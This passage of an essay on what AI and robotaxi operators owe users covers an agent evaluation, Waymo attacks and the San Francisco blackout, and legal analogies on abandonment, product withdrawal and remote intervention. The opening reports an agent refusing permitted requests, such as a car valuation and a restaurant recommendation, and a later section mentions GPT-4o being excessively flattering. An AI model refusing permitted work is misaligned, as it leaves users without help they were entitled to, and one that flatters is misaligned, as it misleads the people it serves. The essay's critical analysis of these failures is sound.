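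Seven rule-based programs checked for specific behaviour, such as offering the user a chance to confirm a purchase. The main result came from a second model, gpt-4o, which compared each answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do. The agent passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones.

In all seven failures, the agent declined a request that was within its authority. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that valuations were outside its authorisation. It also would not recommend a restaurant, because it treated the list of approved sellers as a list of everything it was allowed to discuss. Greenwood attributes these refusals to a conflict between the duty to act for the user and the duty to stay within limits, with the model refusing when in doubt.

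Wrongly refusing to give a user the price of a Honda does little harm, because the user can look it up, but the same habit could make the woman moving flats lose her new home. An operator that trains or instructs its agents to be cautious should count both wrongful refusals and unauthorised actions as errors.

The evaluation cannot show how common such errors are. It covered one small model from 2024, and current agents are far more capable. Each scenario was one request and one written answer, so the agent never carried out a task or had a chance to correct itself. Greenwood chose the scenarios to test particular duties, so they are not a sample of what people ask for. He also did not measure how much the judging model's scores vary, and some of the failures differed from those in a run the previous December.

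The pass mark was lenient, too. One answer passed with a score of 0.5 out of 1 without explicitly mentioning commissions. At least one failure is also debatable. The agent refused to produce a credit report on John Doe for the user to give to a bank. The expected answer was to produce it with care, but many people would want an agent to ask first what right the user had to it.

### The attacked passenger

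The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026) describes an attack in San Francisco that January. A man punched the windows of a Waymo carrying Doug Fulop and two other people, tried to lift the car and shouted that he wanted to kill them. The passengers called the police and Waymo. Waymo said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be all right with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders distracted the man by cheering him on, and he moved far enough away for the car to leave.

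In May, two men stopped a Waymo carrying Sherman Watson. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026), one of them grabbed the bumper, and as they smashed the windows and climbed on the car, remote support declined Watson's request to move it. Barmann (2026) reports in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* that the attack lasted about ten minutes. Watson was in the front passenger seat when the windscreen shattered, and he could not sound the horn.

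An operator is usually right to prevent its cars from driving at people, and staying put can also be safest for the passenger. After five men on e-bikes surrounded his Waymo in Los Angeles, Anders Sorman-Nilsson said that he had felt safe inside and that a human driver might have panicked and made things worse, according to a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. But anyone can exploit a car that always stops for people. Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026) relays a report from November about a man who boxed in the cars and threw eggs at them.

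Suppose an attacker is standing in front of a driverless car and hammering on the windscreen, and the passenger tells the car to go.

| View | What the operator owes the passenger | May the car push forward? |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier | Police, someone on the line and any safe way out, such as reversing | Slowly, if her life is in danger and nothing else will work |
| Bailment | Care of her belongings and an account of any damage | No answer |
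| Fiduciary | A decision made for her safety, not to spare the company a lawsuit | Only as far as other people's rights allow |
| Contract | Whatever it promised, plus reasonable care | Only if a reasonable operator would do it |
| Control | A horn, a way to request an escape and a person who can order one | Not on her command alone |

Under every view except bailment, the operator should call for help and reverse if the road behind is clear. The views differ on who should decide when there is no clear way out, and on what grounds.

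According to the carrier view, the operator took away the passenger's means of escape when it replaced a taxi driver who could have driven off, so it must provide some substitute. It must aid her even though it did not cause the attack. But it also owes care to people outside the car, and its duty to her would not justify running over a bystander.

On the fiduciary view, the operator's reason for refusing matters as much as the refusal. An operator that holds the car still to protect the person in front can still be loyal to the passenger, but not if it does so only to avoid bad publicity. Good faith also requires the operator to tell her the real reason. A single ride would not meet Lange's conditions for a fiduciary relationship, so this duty would have to rest on the fact that the operator took over the decision whether to flee.

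The contract view relies on the choices customers make afterwards. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a time and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. Losing customers gives Waymo a reason to improve, but that could not get him out of the car in January. If the terms had warned him that the car would not move while someone stood nearby, he might have chosen another taxi, but the warning would not have settled whether the policy was reasonable.

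The control view would give the passenger more power, but it cannot let her order the car to drive at someone. Her claim to control what happens to her own body does not give her power over someone else's. A frightened passenger may also misjudge the danger, and a malicious one could order the car into a crowd.

The Autopian's *Waymo Incident That Trapped Harassed Passengers In Car* asks whether the standards for human self-defence can reasonably apply to a machine. An attacker breaking into a car has a weaker claim not to be pushed aside than a bystander in front of it. Software may be unable to tell them apart, so a trained person should decide. The car should first sound its horn and try to reverse or steer around anyone in the way. If that fails, the trained person should be able to move the car forward at walking pace, provided the attacker is breaking in and nobody else is in the way.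 If a bystander is in front, the car should stay where it is.

The airline test helps distinguish the two San Francisco attacks. In January the locked doors and windows were holding, so Waymo's advice to wait was defensible on what its staff knew, however frightening it was for the passengers. In May, Watson's windscreen was breaking. If the support staff could see or hear that, their refusal to try any movement is much harder to defend. By then Waymo also knew that such attacks happened, and it had had four months to let passengers sound the horn. *Williams* requires an airline to judge the facts of the case, and a fixed policy of never moving the car involves no such judgment.

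Afterwards Waymo refused to give Watson the video of the attack, saying he had offered no proper legal justification. Barmann reports that the police could not seek a warrant for it unless Waymo wanted to press charges. The law of bailment offers little guidance on moving the car, but it supports Watson's request. A warehouse that returned a crate with a smashed lid would have to explain what had happened, and Waymo should owe a passenger at least as much.

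## What is owed when service breaks down or is withdrawn

An operator can strand a user without refusing her anything. Its system may fail during a task, as the cars did in Wuhan, or the company may close a product that people rely on. Both are abandonment, which means ending or failing to continue a service that someone still depends on. A breakdown tends to leave the user needing help within minutes, while a withdrawal may leave her looking for a replacement for months.

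### A sick guest on a winter night

On 23 January 1905 Orlando Depue, a cattle buyer, called at the Flatau family's farm in Minnesota, about seven miles from his home. It was too dark to value their cattle, so he asked to stay the night. The family refused but gave him supper, and afterwards he fell ill. Depue testified that he fainted and asked again to stay. The Flataus denied this account. The son helped him into his sleigh, put the reins over his shoulders because he could not hold them, and started the horses towards home. A farmer found him by the road the next morning, nearly frozen to death, and he lost several fingers.

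In *Depue v. Flatau* (1907), Justice Brown of the Minnesota Supreme Court accepted that the law does not generally require people to act as Good Samaritans. But he held that people who can see that their own carelessness would injure someone must take care to avoid it, and that this duty is stricter when the other person is ill or helpless. The trial judge had dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court sent it back for a jury to decide whether the Flataus had known how ill their guest was.

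If the family knew Depue's condition, they wronged him by sending him out into the cold, helpless and alone. Brown did not hold that they had to give him a bed. They might have had no room, or they might have been able to send word to his friends or a neighbour. Similarly, an operator whose system fails does not always have to finish the job, but it should not leave the user in a worse position than necessary. If a robotaxi cannot complete a trip but can reach the roadside, the company should ensure that it stops there rather than in a fast lane.

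The opinion is inconsistent about how much the Flataus had to know. Brown asks whether they knew or ought to have known of Depue's condition, but elsewhere he requires that they knew and appreciated it. The difference matters for AI because an operator that never checks on its stalled cars will know very little about the people in them. "Ought to have known" seems the right moral test for a company that could have checked and did not.

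Brown also relied on a Kentucky case about a drunk man named Marrs, whom railway workers found asleep in their yard. They woke him and ordered him off the tracks, and about 40 minutes later they ran over him. The Kentucky court held that they should have either seen him safely out of the yard or taken care not to hit him. Telling someone to leave is not enough if they may be unable to leave safely.

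### Walking back along the track

Fira Kadymir was 72 when a blackout stopped her subway train between two stations in Brooklyn on 14 August 2003. The passengers heard no announcements for about 40 minutes. Then staff told them to climb down a ladder and walk along the track to the nearest station. Kadymir said she slipped on an oily patch after eight or ten steps and hurt herself.

In *Kadymir v New York City Tr. Auth* (2008), three of the four judges in the Appellate Division, Second Department, dismissed Kadymir's claim over her evacuation from a train that had stopped between stations. They treated the evacuation as a governmental decision, for which a public body is usually immune, and said she had not shown that staff knew she in particular needed help on the track. Justice Carni dissented. He thought the Transit Authority owed her a safe way out because it was running a train service,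 and that it still owed her this after the train stopped. The Authority had had at least 40 minutes to prepare and had not shown that it had any plan for such stops.

A private robotaxi company would not normally have this immunity, so the majority's reasoning offers it little help. Carni's reasoning applies to it easily. He wrote that an emergency does not excuse a carrier that should have anticipated it, and that the question was whether the Authority could foresee a stop between stations, whatever caused it. Trains also stop for breakdowns and accidents, so such a stop was foreseeable even though nobody in Brooklyn could have predicted a blackout that began in Ohio. The operator of a driverless fleet can likewise foresee that some of its cars will stop where passengers cannot safely get out.

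### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and some Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of junctions, where other drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that these requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

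Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96 per cent of these ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 required someone to retrieve the car. Waymo added that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The cars that waited at junctions were doing what Waymo had designed them to do, but its staff could not answer their requests quickly enough. A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose remote staff can answer 80 requests a minute and a blackout raises demand to 90. After ten minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and a new request waits a little over a minute. After 55 minutes, 550 cars are waiting, and a new request waits about seven minutes. An operator should therefore start taking cars off the road soon after requests outpace its staff.

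Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests. It also planned an update to let them cross dark junctions "more decisively", according to Smart Cities Dive. Stanford CIS noticed that pictures of the evening showed robotaxis blocking one another. Freeing one car may require moving another first, which is hard if remote staff deal with each car separately.

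In its first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo blamed the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. That may explain the traffic, but it does not excuse the backlog, because a company that ordinarily relies on remote staff should expect to need more of them when a city loses power.

### What the Commission asked and decided

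On 6 January 2026 the Commission asked companies how many cars had stopped and for how long, whether passengers were inside, and how they got out. Waymo gave the number of stops, but not how long they lasted or how many of the cars were carrying people. It said it tells riders in a stuck car to stay seated with their seatbelts fastened, although they may choose to leave. Its support staff contact riders when the software detects an interruption, and riders can call them from the car's screen or the app.

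The Commission also asked what response time would be reasonable if it set a standard for customer support. Waymo opposed any standard, because staffing and response times change as fleets grow and cars need less help. Tesla (2026) also thought each company was best placed to set its own response times. These are good arguments against telling a company how many staff to employ. But a limit on how long a stranded passenger waits would leave the company free to meet it with more staff, better software or fewer cars on the road.

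Waymo also said there was no sign that customers had generally waited unreasonably long. That may be true on average, but a useful standard would cover the unusual evenings when hundreds of passengers call at once, because that is when a passenger most needs an answer.

In May the Commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams and how it communicates with riders, and staff approved its expansion in August. The approval letter, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), also rejected a protest from San Diego's transit agency, which feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. Staff said that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo's safety plan must explain how passengers will receive a "timely and complete response", but the Commission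 has not defined "timely" in minutes. The proposed decision that the CPUC circulated in September would not define it either, and deals with matters such as permits and airports.

To help emergency services, California lets an official tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. This rule does not ensure that anyone answers a frightened passenger.

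### What a safe stop includes

An automated car that cannot continue should reach what engineers call a "minimal risk condition", which often means stopping. Even a stable stop can leave the passenger in danger. *Depue* and Carni's dissent suggest that the operator has more to do after the car stops.

When a user calls for help, someone has to answer. California already requires driverless test cars to have a two-way link with a remote operator, as Tesla pointed out, but the link is little use if nobody answers. The person who does also needs the authority to send help, or a direct line to someone with that authority.

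The passenger needs to know why the car has stopped, roughly how long the wait will be, and whether it is safer to stay inside. Saying "we don't know yet" after two minutes is better than the 40 minutes of silence on Kadymir's train, because it lets the passenger decide whether to call the police.

The passenger also needs a way out of the car. Waymo advises her to stay seated unless she judges otherwise, which is reasonable but leaves the decision to the person who may know least about the traffic. The operator can look through the car's cameras and tell her when to get out and on which side. A blind passenger may need someone to come to the door, and the Commission's rules require the safety plan to protect passengers with disabilities.

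If none of this gets her out, the operator must send someone. The duty to aid in section 314A supports this, at least if the company is a carrier. The operator should not leave this to emergency workers, who moved at least two Waymo cars during the San Francisco power failure. New tools let Waymo's staff arrange a replacement ride, which would keep a passenger from being stranded on a dark street.

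The agent arranging the woman's move can stop safely at a point where she still has either the old flat or the new one. If it fails after that point, she needs a person at the operator who can help her pay the deposit before the deadline.

### Why some companies need permission to stop

An operator has time to plan when it closes a product, but not when the product breaks down. In some industries, American law does not let a company decide alone to end a service. Under 47 U.S.C. 214, a telephone company may not discontinue, reduce or impair service to a community until the Federal Communications Commission certifies that doing so will not harm the public. When deciding, the agency has considered how much it would cost the company to continue, how much people need the service, and whether they can get an adequate alternative at a reasonable price.

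Railways face a similar rule in 49 U.S.C. 10903. To abandon a line, a railway must apply to the Surface Transportation Board, which must consider the effect on rural communities. Under a neighbouring section, others can offer to buy or subsidise the line, and the railway must tell them what that would cost.

These rules exist partly because customers arrange their lives around a service. A mill owner may have built beside a railway because trains ran there. When the railway decides whether to close the line, it counts its own losses from running trains but not the mill's losses from doing without them, whereas a regulator can count both.

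Neither statute covers a hosted AI product. As moral models, they fit the man who lives alone better than they fit most users, because he depends on one company's servers for his medicines and his daughter's peace of mind. A permission rule would make sense for alarms and medical devices with few substitutes, but it would be excessive for a program that suggests recipes.

### How a doctor may leave a patient

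Doctors don't need a regulator's permission to stop treating a patient, but they must give the patient enough notice to find another doctor and provide necessary care in the meantime. In *Ricks v. Budge* (1937), a man went to hospital for further treatment of a badly infected hand, and his doctor refused to continue because of an old unpaid bill. The man went to another hospital and later lost a finger. The Utah Supreme Court held that a jury could find the doctor liable for abandoning him. Under the American Medical Association's ethical code, doctors should also help transfer the patient's care where appropriate.

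An operator could follow nearly the same procedure. It would announce the date, keep the essential functions running, send the user's records to the new provider and check that the new system works before switching off the old one. As in *Ricks*, an unpaid bill would not excuse it from these steps.

The procedure works badly when nobody else will take the patient. In *Payton v. Weaver* (1982), a California doctor stopped treating Brenda Payton, who needed dialysis to live, after long disputes over her conduct and her failure to follow treatment. He had given her notice and a list of other clinics, but she could not find one that would accept her. The court held that he had done enough, but suggested that the hospitals in an area might have to share the burden of such patients.

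For the few users who cannot find a replacement service, sharing responsibility among several operators, or giving it to a public body, seems a promising answer. It is unfair to make one small company serve such a user forever, and cruel to treat a list of providers who will refuse her as a transfer.

### Three products people lost

The Argus II, a retinal implant made by the Californian company Second Sight, gave some blind people crude vision by sending signals from a camera on a pair of glasses to electrodes in the eye. Its users depended on the company for repairs and upgrades, as users of a hosted system do, though the implant was not an AI system. Embodied sold Moxie, a talking robot for young children, for $799. The robot needed Embodied's servers to hold a conversation. GPT-4o was an OpenAI model that many people used through ChatGPT, some of them for companionship.

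| | Argus II | Moxie | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | Second Sight phased it out from 2019 and dismissed most of its staff in March 2020 | Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing | OpenAI removed it in August 2025, restored it for paying users within days, and retired it on 13 February 2026 |
| Notice | A letter about the phase-out, but little word of the layoffs | A warning that the robots would soon stop working, with no firm date | None in August 2025, then 15 days |
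| How users responded | Some looked for spare parts through other patients | Parents posted videos of children in tears | Users protested online and signed petitions |
| What was left | A device in the eye with little or no support | Software to run the robot from a home computer | Newer models and users' chat histories |

Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris, who investigated the Argus II for *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022, counted more than 350 people worldwide with the implant. Those people were in the worst position, because they could not buy another company's processor to work with the electrodes, and removing an implant means more surgery. GPT-4o's users could immediately continue most tasks with newer models. Some lost a way of talking they were attached to, which is a real loss, but one people can usually recover from.

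Companies also close products for different reasons. Embodied said that an investor had pulled out and it could not afford to continue. OpenAI was not running out of money when it retired GPT-4o. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, though with hundreds of millions of users in total, that could be hundreds of thousands of people. A solvent company that closes a product to simplify its range can fairly be expected to spend more on easing the closure for users than one that cannot pay its staff.

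### Notice, records and money

The right length of notice depends on how long it takes to replace the system. Fifteen days is plenty for someone who used GPT-4o to tidy up her letters. The man with the care system might need three months to choose another product, teach it his routine and run the two side by side. The number of people affected is a poor guide to how much notice to give, because the last users of an old product may find it hardest to switch.

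Giving notice is harder for a failing company. A public warning may scare off the investor who would have saved it, so directors have a reason to keep quiet until it is too late. Some of the protection therefore has to be in place before the company gets into trouble.

A reserve fund could pay for continued service. Suppose a care system costs $15 a month per user to run. Six months of continued service would cost $90, which a user who stays for three years could cover by paying $2.50 a month. Keeping only the alarm and the medicine reminders going, at $4 a month, would reduce the total to $24, or about 67 cents a month over the same three years. The fund would be nearly empty in a company's first year, when the company may be most likely to fail, so new operators would also need insurance or a deposit. The company's other creditors must also be unable to claim the fund.

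British travel companies already fund a similar scheme for package holidays. They pay a small levy on each customer, and the scheme protects people if a company collapses. When Thomas Cook failed in September 2019, the Civil Aviation Authority flew about 140,000 people home.

Exporting data is cheaper, and China's rules for AI companions already let users copy their chat histories. But a long transcript is of little use to a new care system. The operator should provide the facts a replacement needs, such as when the man takes his medicines and whom to call if he does not answer, in a form that other systems can read.

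### Code and continued repairs

After announcing its closure, Embodied released OpenMoxie, software that let families run the robot without the company's servers. This was generous and probably saved some robots from being thrown away. But parents had to update the robot while the old service still worked, set up a server at home, and pay another company for the language model that produced the conversation. Many families could not do this, and the man living alone almost certainly couldn't.

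Releasing code is therefore most useful if it lets another business or a charity take over the service for everyone. An operator could deposit the software with a third party, to be released if the operator fails. The operator may not be able to deposit a model it licenses from a separate developer, so its contract with the developer should allow a successor to keep using the model for a time. Users' private records should be left out of the deposit and go to the users, or to a new operator they have accepted.

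Even a product that runs in someone's home needs updates. An unpatched alarm may stop working with a new telephone network, or let a burglar discover when the house is empty. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will generally require manufacturers of connected products to deal with security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. In the United States, Federal Trade Commission staff examined 184 connected products in 2024 and could not find on the manufacturers' websites how long 163 of them would receive updates. Without that information, buyers cannot choose the product with the longest support.

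### Services that have to end

Nobody can promise to run a service for ever, because companies fail, parts wear out, and engineers who maintain an old model have less time to improve a new one. The US Supreme Court recognised a limit of this kind in *Brooks-Scanlon v. Railroad Commission of Louisiana* (1920), after Louisiana had ordered a timber company to keep running a small railway at a loss. Justice Holmes wrote that the state could not make the owner carry on a losing business.

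This rules out a duty to provide the service forever, but not a duty to wind it down properly. The cost of six months' support is limited, and a company can include it in the price from the beginning. If that cost raises the price so much that nobody buys the product, that is a reason to shorten the period or protect only the essential functions.

Some services should end because they are dangerous, but GPT-4o is an awkward case. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that made it excessively flattering, and families later sued the company, alleging that conversations with the model had contributed to suicides. Some of the people who protested most strongly against losing GPT-4o may have been among those it was harming, but suddenly removing a companion from someone in distress could also be dangerous.

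Suppose, as a simplified example, that withdrawing a system abruptly would seriously harm 10 users in 10,000, while a three-month transition would cut that to 2. If the system itself seriously harms 2 users in 10,000 each month, the transition is the better choice, because it leads to 8 cases in all, 6 from the system and 2 from the withdrawal. If the system harms 3 a month, the total is 11, and the operator should switch it off now and spend what it can on helping people directly. The operator should be quicker to stop if the system also harms outsiders who never chose it.

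The operator can often withdraw just the dangerous part of a service. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on freeways because of an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A freeway ban need not strand a passenger who can travel by ordinary streets, but even an immediate order has to let a car already on the freeway take its passenger off it.

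### Who should decide when a service ends

The five views differ little on breakdowns. Each is compatible with the idea that an operator should answer a stranded passenger, although on the contract view it is better for companies to compete over response times than for a regulator to set them. The views differ much more on withdrawal.

The carrier view supports having the operator ask an outsider for permission to withdraw a service when users have no good alternative. The contract view leaves the decision to the company, provided it honours its terms, and users who want a longer commitment can pay for one. This is reasonable for an office that buys software with a ten-year support agreement, but less convincing when the terms let the operator stop at any time without notice, as Waymo's do.

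Under the fiduciary view, the operator may decide, but it has to weigh the users' interests and tell them early about a serious risk of closure. The bailment view covers the man's records but not the service itself. Supporters of user control would want him, or someone he trusts, to have the means to keep the system running. They would add that GPT-4o's users got it back in August 2025 only because OpenAI changed its mind, and lost it again when the company chose to withdraw it.

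For products with good substitutes, notice and export are probably enough. For an implant or an alarm, the carrier view is more convincing when combined with a reserve fund for companies that fail. How far to extend these stronger duties depends on facts that few people outside the companies know.

Operators could publish both the average wait for stranded passengers and the waits on the worst days. Researchers could follow people for a year after a product closes and record how many found a replacement, how long it took, and who came to harm in the meantime. If nearly everyone had replaced a discontinued care system within two weeks, a six-month fund would be hard to justify. Economists can also test the contract view's warning about prices and small companies. Once the EU's duty to fix security flaws takes effect, they can compare how many new firms sell connected products there and elsewhere,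 and what buyers pay.

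## When an operator may intervene from a distance

When a service breaks down, its users usually want help from the operator, whose staff are often far away. The passengers stranded in Wuhan needed someone at Baidu to move their cars. But an operator that can move a stalled car from an office can probably also stop one that is working well. Remote intervention means any action from a distance that stops, steers, locks, monitors, disables or alters a system in use. A dependent user can seldom prevent or escape it.

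### Four purposes

An operator may step in to rescue the user, for instance by halting an AI agent that is about to send her savings to a fraudster. It may also want to protect other people, enforce a debt or rule, or improve the product. The purpose affects how long the operator can wait. A fraudulent payment may go through within seconds, whereas an unpaid bill or a planned improvement can nearly always wait until the user is somewhere safe.

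Many interventions serve several purposes. Neuman (2026), in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*, reports that Waymo disabled a robotaxi and alerted police when two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it. Toy guns at a car window can frighten people or provoke real gunfire, so stopping the car was probably justified. The drinking alone would have been a poor reason to leave two children in a disabled car. Locking them in until officers arrived would have needed a stronger reason still, because it would have meant detaining them.

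### How remote assistance works

In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff help automated vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff may only give a truck information or advice. Waymo described a similar arrangement for robotaxis in its reply, and its *Fleet response* (2024) explains what the staff see.

The car normally starts the process. For example, if it reaches roadworks and cannot tell which lane the cones close, it sends a question, which Waymo's system passes to an available worker with the right certification. She can look through the car's exterior cameras, rewind the video and see a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. She can then answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or suggest a path.

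A Waymo car keeps making its own decisions while it waits for a remote worker's advice, and it usually resolves the problem before she replies. If her advice arrives, the car checks it against current conditions. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. If a car remains stuck, a roadside worker may have to drive it away.

Nobody at Waymo watches each car continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000. Tesla gives its staff more direct power, as it explained in its letter to Markey.

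| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can tell the car | Answers to its questions, a lane to use, a possible path | A path or new destination, a short nudge forwards or backwards, locking or unlocking the doors, restarting its systems |
| Moving the car directly | At 2 mph, to get a stopped car off a fast road (unused outside training as of February 2026) | At up to 10 mph, after everything else has failed |
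| What the car still decides | Whether and how to follow a suggestion | Whether to grant direct control |

A car's ability to reject bad advice is a useful safeguard, but a car that asks for help because it is unsure may not recognise a wrong answer. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The seven companies Markey asked all refused to tell him how often their staff intervene. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a robotaxi and its remote helpers should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. Outsiders can hardly judge that without knowing how often staff intervene. Markey's office has announced plans for a bill that would include reporting requirements.

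Remote help can also be too weak. During a shooting in Austin, a police officer had to get into a Waymo and drive it out of the way, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a frightened passenger named Slade, who pressed the support button while the car was on a highway and got no answer until it had exited.

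### Tools that help and confine

Several of these tools could be used against the passenger. A worker who can unlock the doors for a firefighter may be able to lock the passenger in, and one who can send the car to a hospital could also send it to a police station. Waymo's support staff can also use cameras inside the car, which will show what she is reading if they are clear enough to show whether she is breathing.

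Operators can design some of this danger away. For example, a door that always opens from the inside once the car has stopped would prevent staff from confining anyone. But no design can separate stopping a car to save a passenger from stopping it to punish her, because the command is the same. Protection against that misuse has to come from rules about when staff may stop a car.

### Sleeping passengers

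*Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, July 2026) opens with the case of Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep in a Waymo on his way home from a birthday party in 2025. A remote worker repeatedly tried to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Los Angeles firefighters woke him nearly an hour after the six-minute trip had ended.

Austin's emergency services recorded 99 such calls in Waymo's first nine months there, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Only about 3 per cent of these calls end with a trip to hospital. But if the remote worker can't tell whether a passenger is breathing, dispatchers have to treat the call as a possible heart attack.

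The response to Kasendar was excessive for a nap and would have been far too slow for a cardiac arrest. An operator should check sooner and more carefully. During the ride, it should normally let a passenger sleep, since sleeping in a taxi is reasonable. It should check on her if she calls or appears ill, or if the car detects something unusual. In December 2025, a Waymo worker checked on a woman in San Francisco who was giving birth on the way to hospital.

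When the ride ends and the passenger doesn't get out, staff should speak to her within a minute or two, then make a louder noise, and then use the camera. If she says she is fine, they should stop watching. If she doesn't respond and they cannot see her breathing, or if she looks ill, they should call for help at once.

The hardest case is someone who is breathing normally but will not wake. The operator could send its own attendant instead of calling an ambulance. Suppose 1,000 passengers do not respond, and 30 of them need hospital treatment. Staff judge that 800 are only asleep and send attendants to them, which cuts emergency calls from 1,000 to 200. If 3 of the sick passengers are among the 800, they will wait longer for an ambulance. The arrangement is acceptable only if the attendants arrive quickly and can recognise an overdose or a stroke.

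An operator that cannot provide this should keep calling 911 and pay towards the cost. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said that local governments were "massively subsidizing" automated driving and that companies have less reason to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it.

### Stopping a borrower's car

In 2014 Michael Corkery and Jessica Silver-Greenberg of The New York Times reported that Mary Bolender, in Las Vegas, tried to take her feverish daughter to an emergency room and found that her van would not start. She was three days behind on a loan payment, and her lender had remotely disabled the van with a starter interrupt, a device that normally prevents an engine from starting but does not stop one that is already running.

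In the United States, under section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted with variations, a lender may repossess a car after default without going to court if it does so without a "breach of the peace". The Code does not define that phrase, but courts have generally found a breach when a repossession agent uses force or threats, or breaks into a locked garage. Many also find one when the agent continues after the borrower objects in person.

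This rule prevents fights, and it often gives the borrower a chance to refuse. If she objects in her driveway, the lender may have to leave and ask a judge. Locking the car remotely also avoids a fight, but it takes away her chance to refuse.

Section 9-609 lets a lender make "equipment" unusable without removing it. However, the Code's definition of equipment excludes goods that people use mainly for personal or household purposes, so a lender that disables a family car has to rely largely on the loan agreement.

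Disabling a device in use is much more dangerous than preventing the next start. One Nevada woman told the Times that her car had shut down on a freeway. A driver who loses power may also lose power steering, and the drivers behind her get no warning. The lender cannot see whether she is in a fast lane or on a railway crossing. The same is true of an AI system in the middle of a task. If an operator shuts off a woman's agent over an unpaid $20 bill just after it has cancelled her lease, she may lose her home.

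California requires used-car dealers that lend to their own customers to warn a borrower several days before disabling her car, and again at least 48 hours before. They must also let her start it in an emergency for at least 24 hours after they disable it, which would have let Bolender get her daughter to hospital.

These devices can also help borrowers, because a lender with fewer losses can lend to people it would otherwise turn away. In an experiment in Uganda, Paul Gertler, Brett Green and Catherine Wolfram studied school-fee loans secured on solar power systems that the lender could lock remotely. The lock reduced defaults by 19 percentage points, and access to the loans raised school enrolment.

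Locking a solar panel over an unpaid debt makes the user's evening unpleasant but seldom leaves anyone stranded. An AI operator collecting a debt should likewise suspend only what the user can safely do without.

### Lange on companions that change overnight

An update is also a remote intervention, even when nobody intends it as one. It can change how an agent handles a payment while its user is on a plane, so an operator should avoid updating a system during a task unless the old version is dangerous.

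Updates to AI companions raise a further problem. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (March 2026), Lange makes an argument about them that does not depend on his four fiduciary duties. He starts with friendship, in which each person's contributions are her own, no outsider can dictate how either person behaves, and no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship continues. An AI companion meets none of these three conditions, because the operator writes its character, can rewrite it, and can replace the model while keeping the name and chat history.

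After an update, the user can complain to the companion, but the operator made the change and is not part of the conversation. Lange compares this to Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Lange says that even if Roxane knew this, she could not hold Christian answerable for the words, because they were not his.

As in his fiduciary argument, Lange holds that an operator takes on obligations when it leads people to rely on its system. He argues that designing something that creates expectations it cannot meet is a further wrong. A companion that remembers a user's troubles and asks about them leads her to expect commitment, but nobody in the conversation has committed to anything. Lange therefore thinks there is a strong but not decisive reason against building such companions, even if the operator never releases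 a harmful update.

The wrong Lange describes differs from domination, which is Pettit's complaint, because it requires a system that invites a personal relationship. An operator with the same power over a system that did not invite one would still dominate its users.

One objection is that parents also control a nanny's relationship with their child. Lange answers that parents can ask a nanny to be gentler at mealtimes but cannot rewrite her character, and would have to hire someone else if they disliked it. That seems right, but it is less clear why somebody inside the conversation has to answer for a change to a companion's character. A user who could reach a person at the company and get her old companion back would have most of what she needed. Lange thinks such remedies only partly replace what is missing, because the company deals with the user as a customer. But a dependent user probably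 cares more about getting the companion back than about who apologises.

The argument is a more convincing reason to restrict updates than to avoid building companions. Lange himself proposes advance notice, an opt-out period, and independent review of updates that affect established relationships.

His argument covers the evening conversations of the man at home, but not the man's medicine reminders, which do not imitate a friend. Yet a bad update to the reminders could hurt the man more than a bad update to the conversations.

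### The Replika study

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the operator of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that children could reach sexual content. Luka strengthened its age checks and removed erotic role play for all users worldwide. Companions answered "let's change the subject" when users tried to start it.

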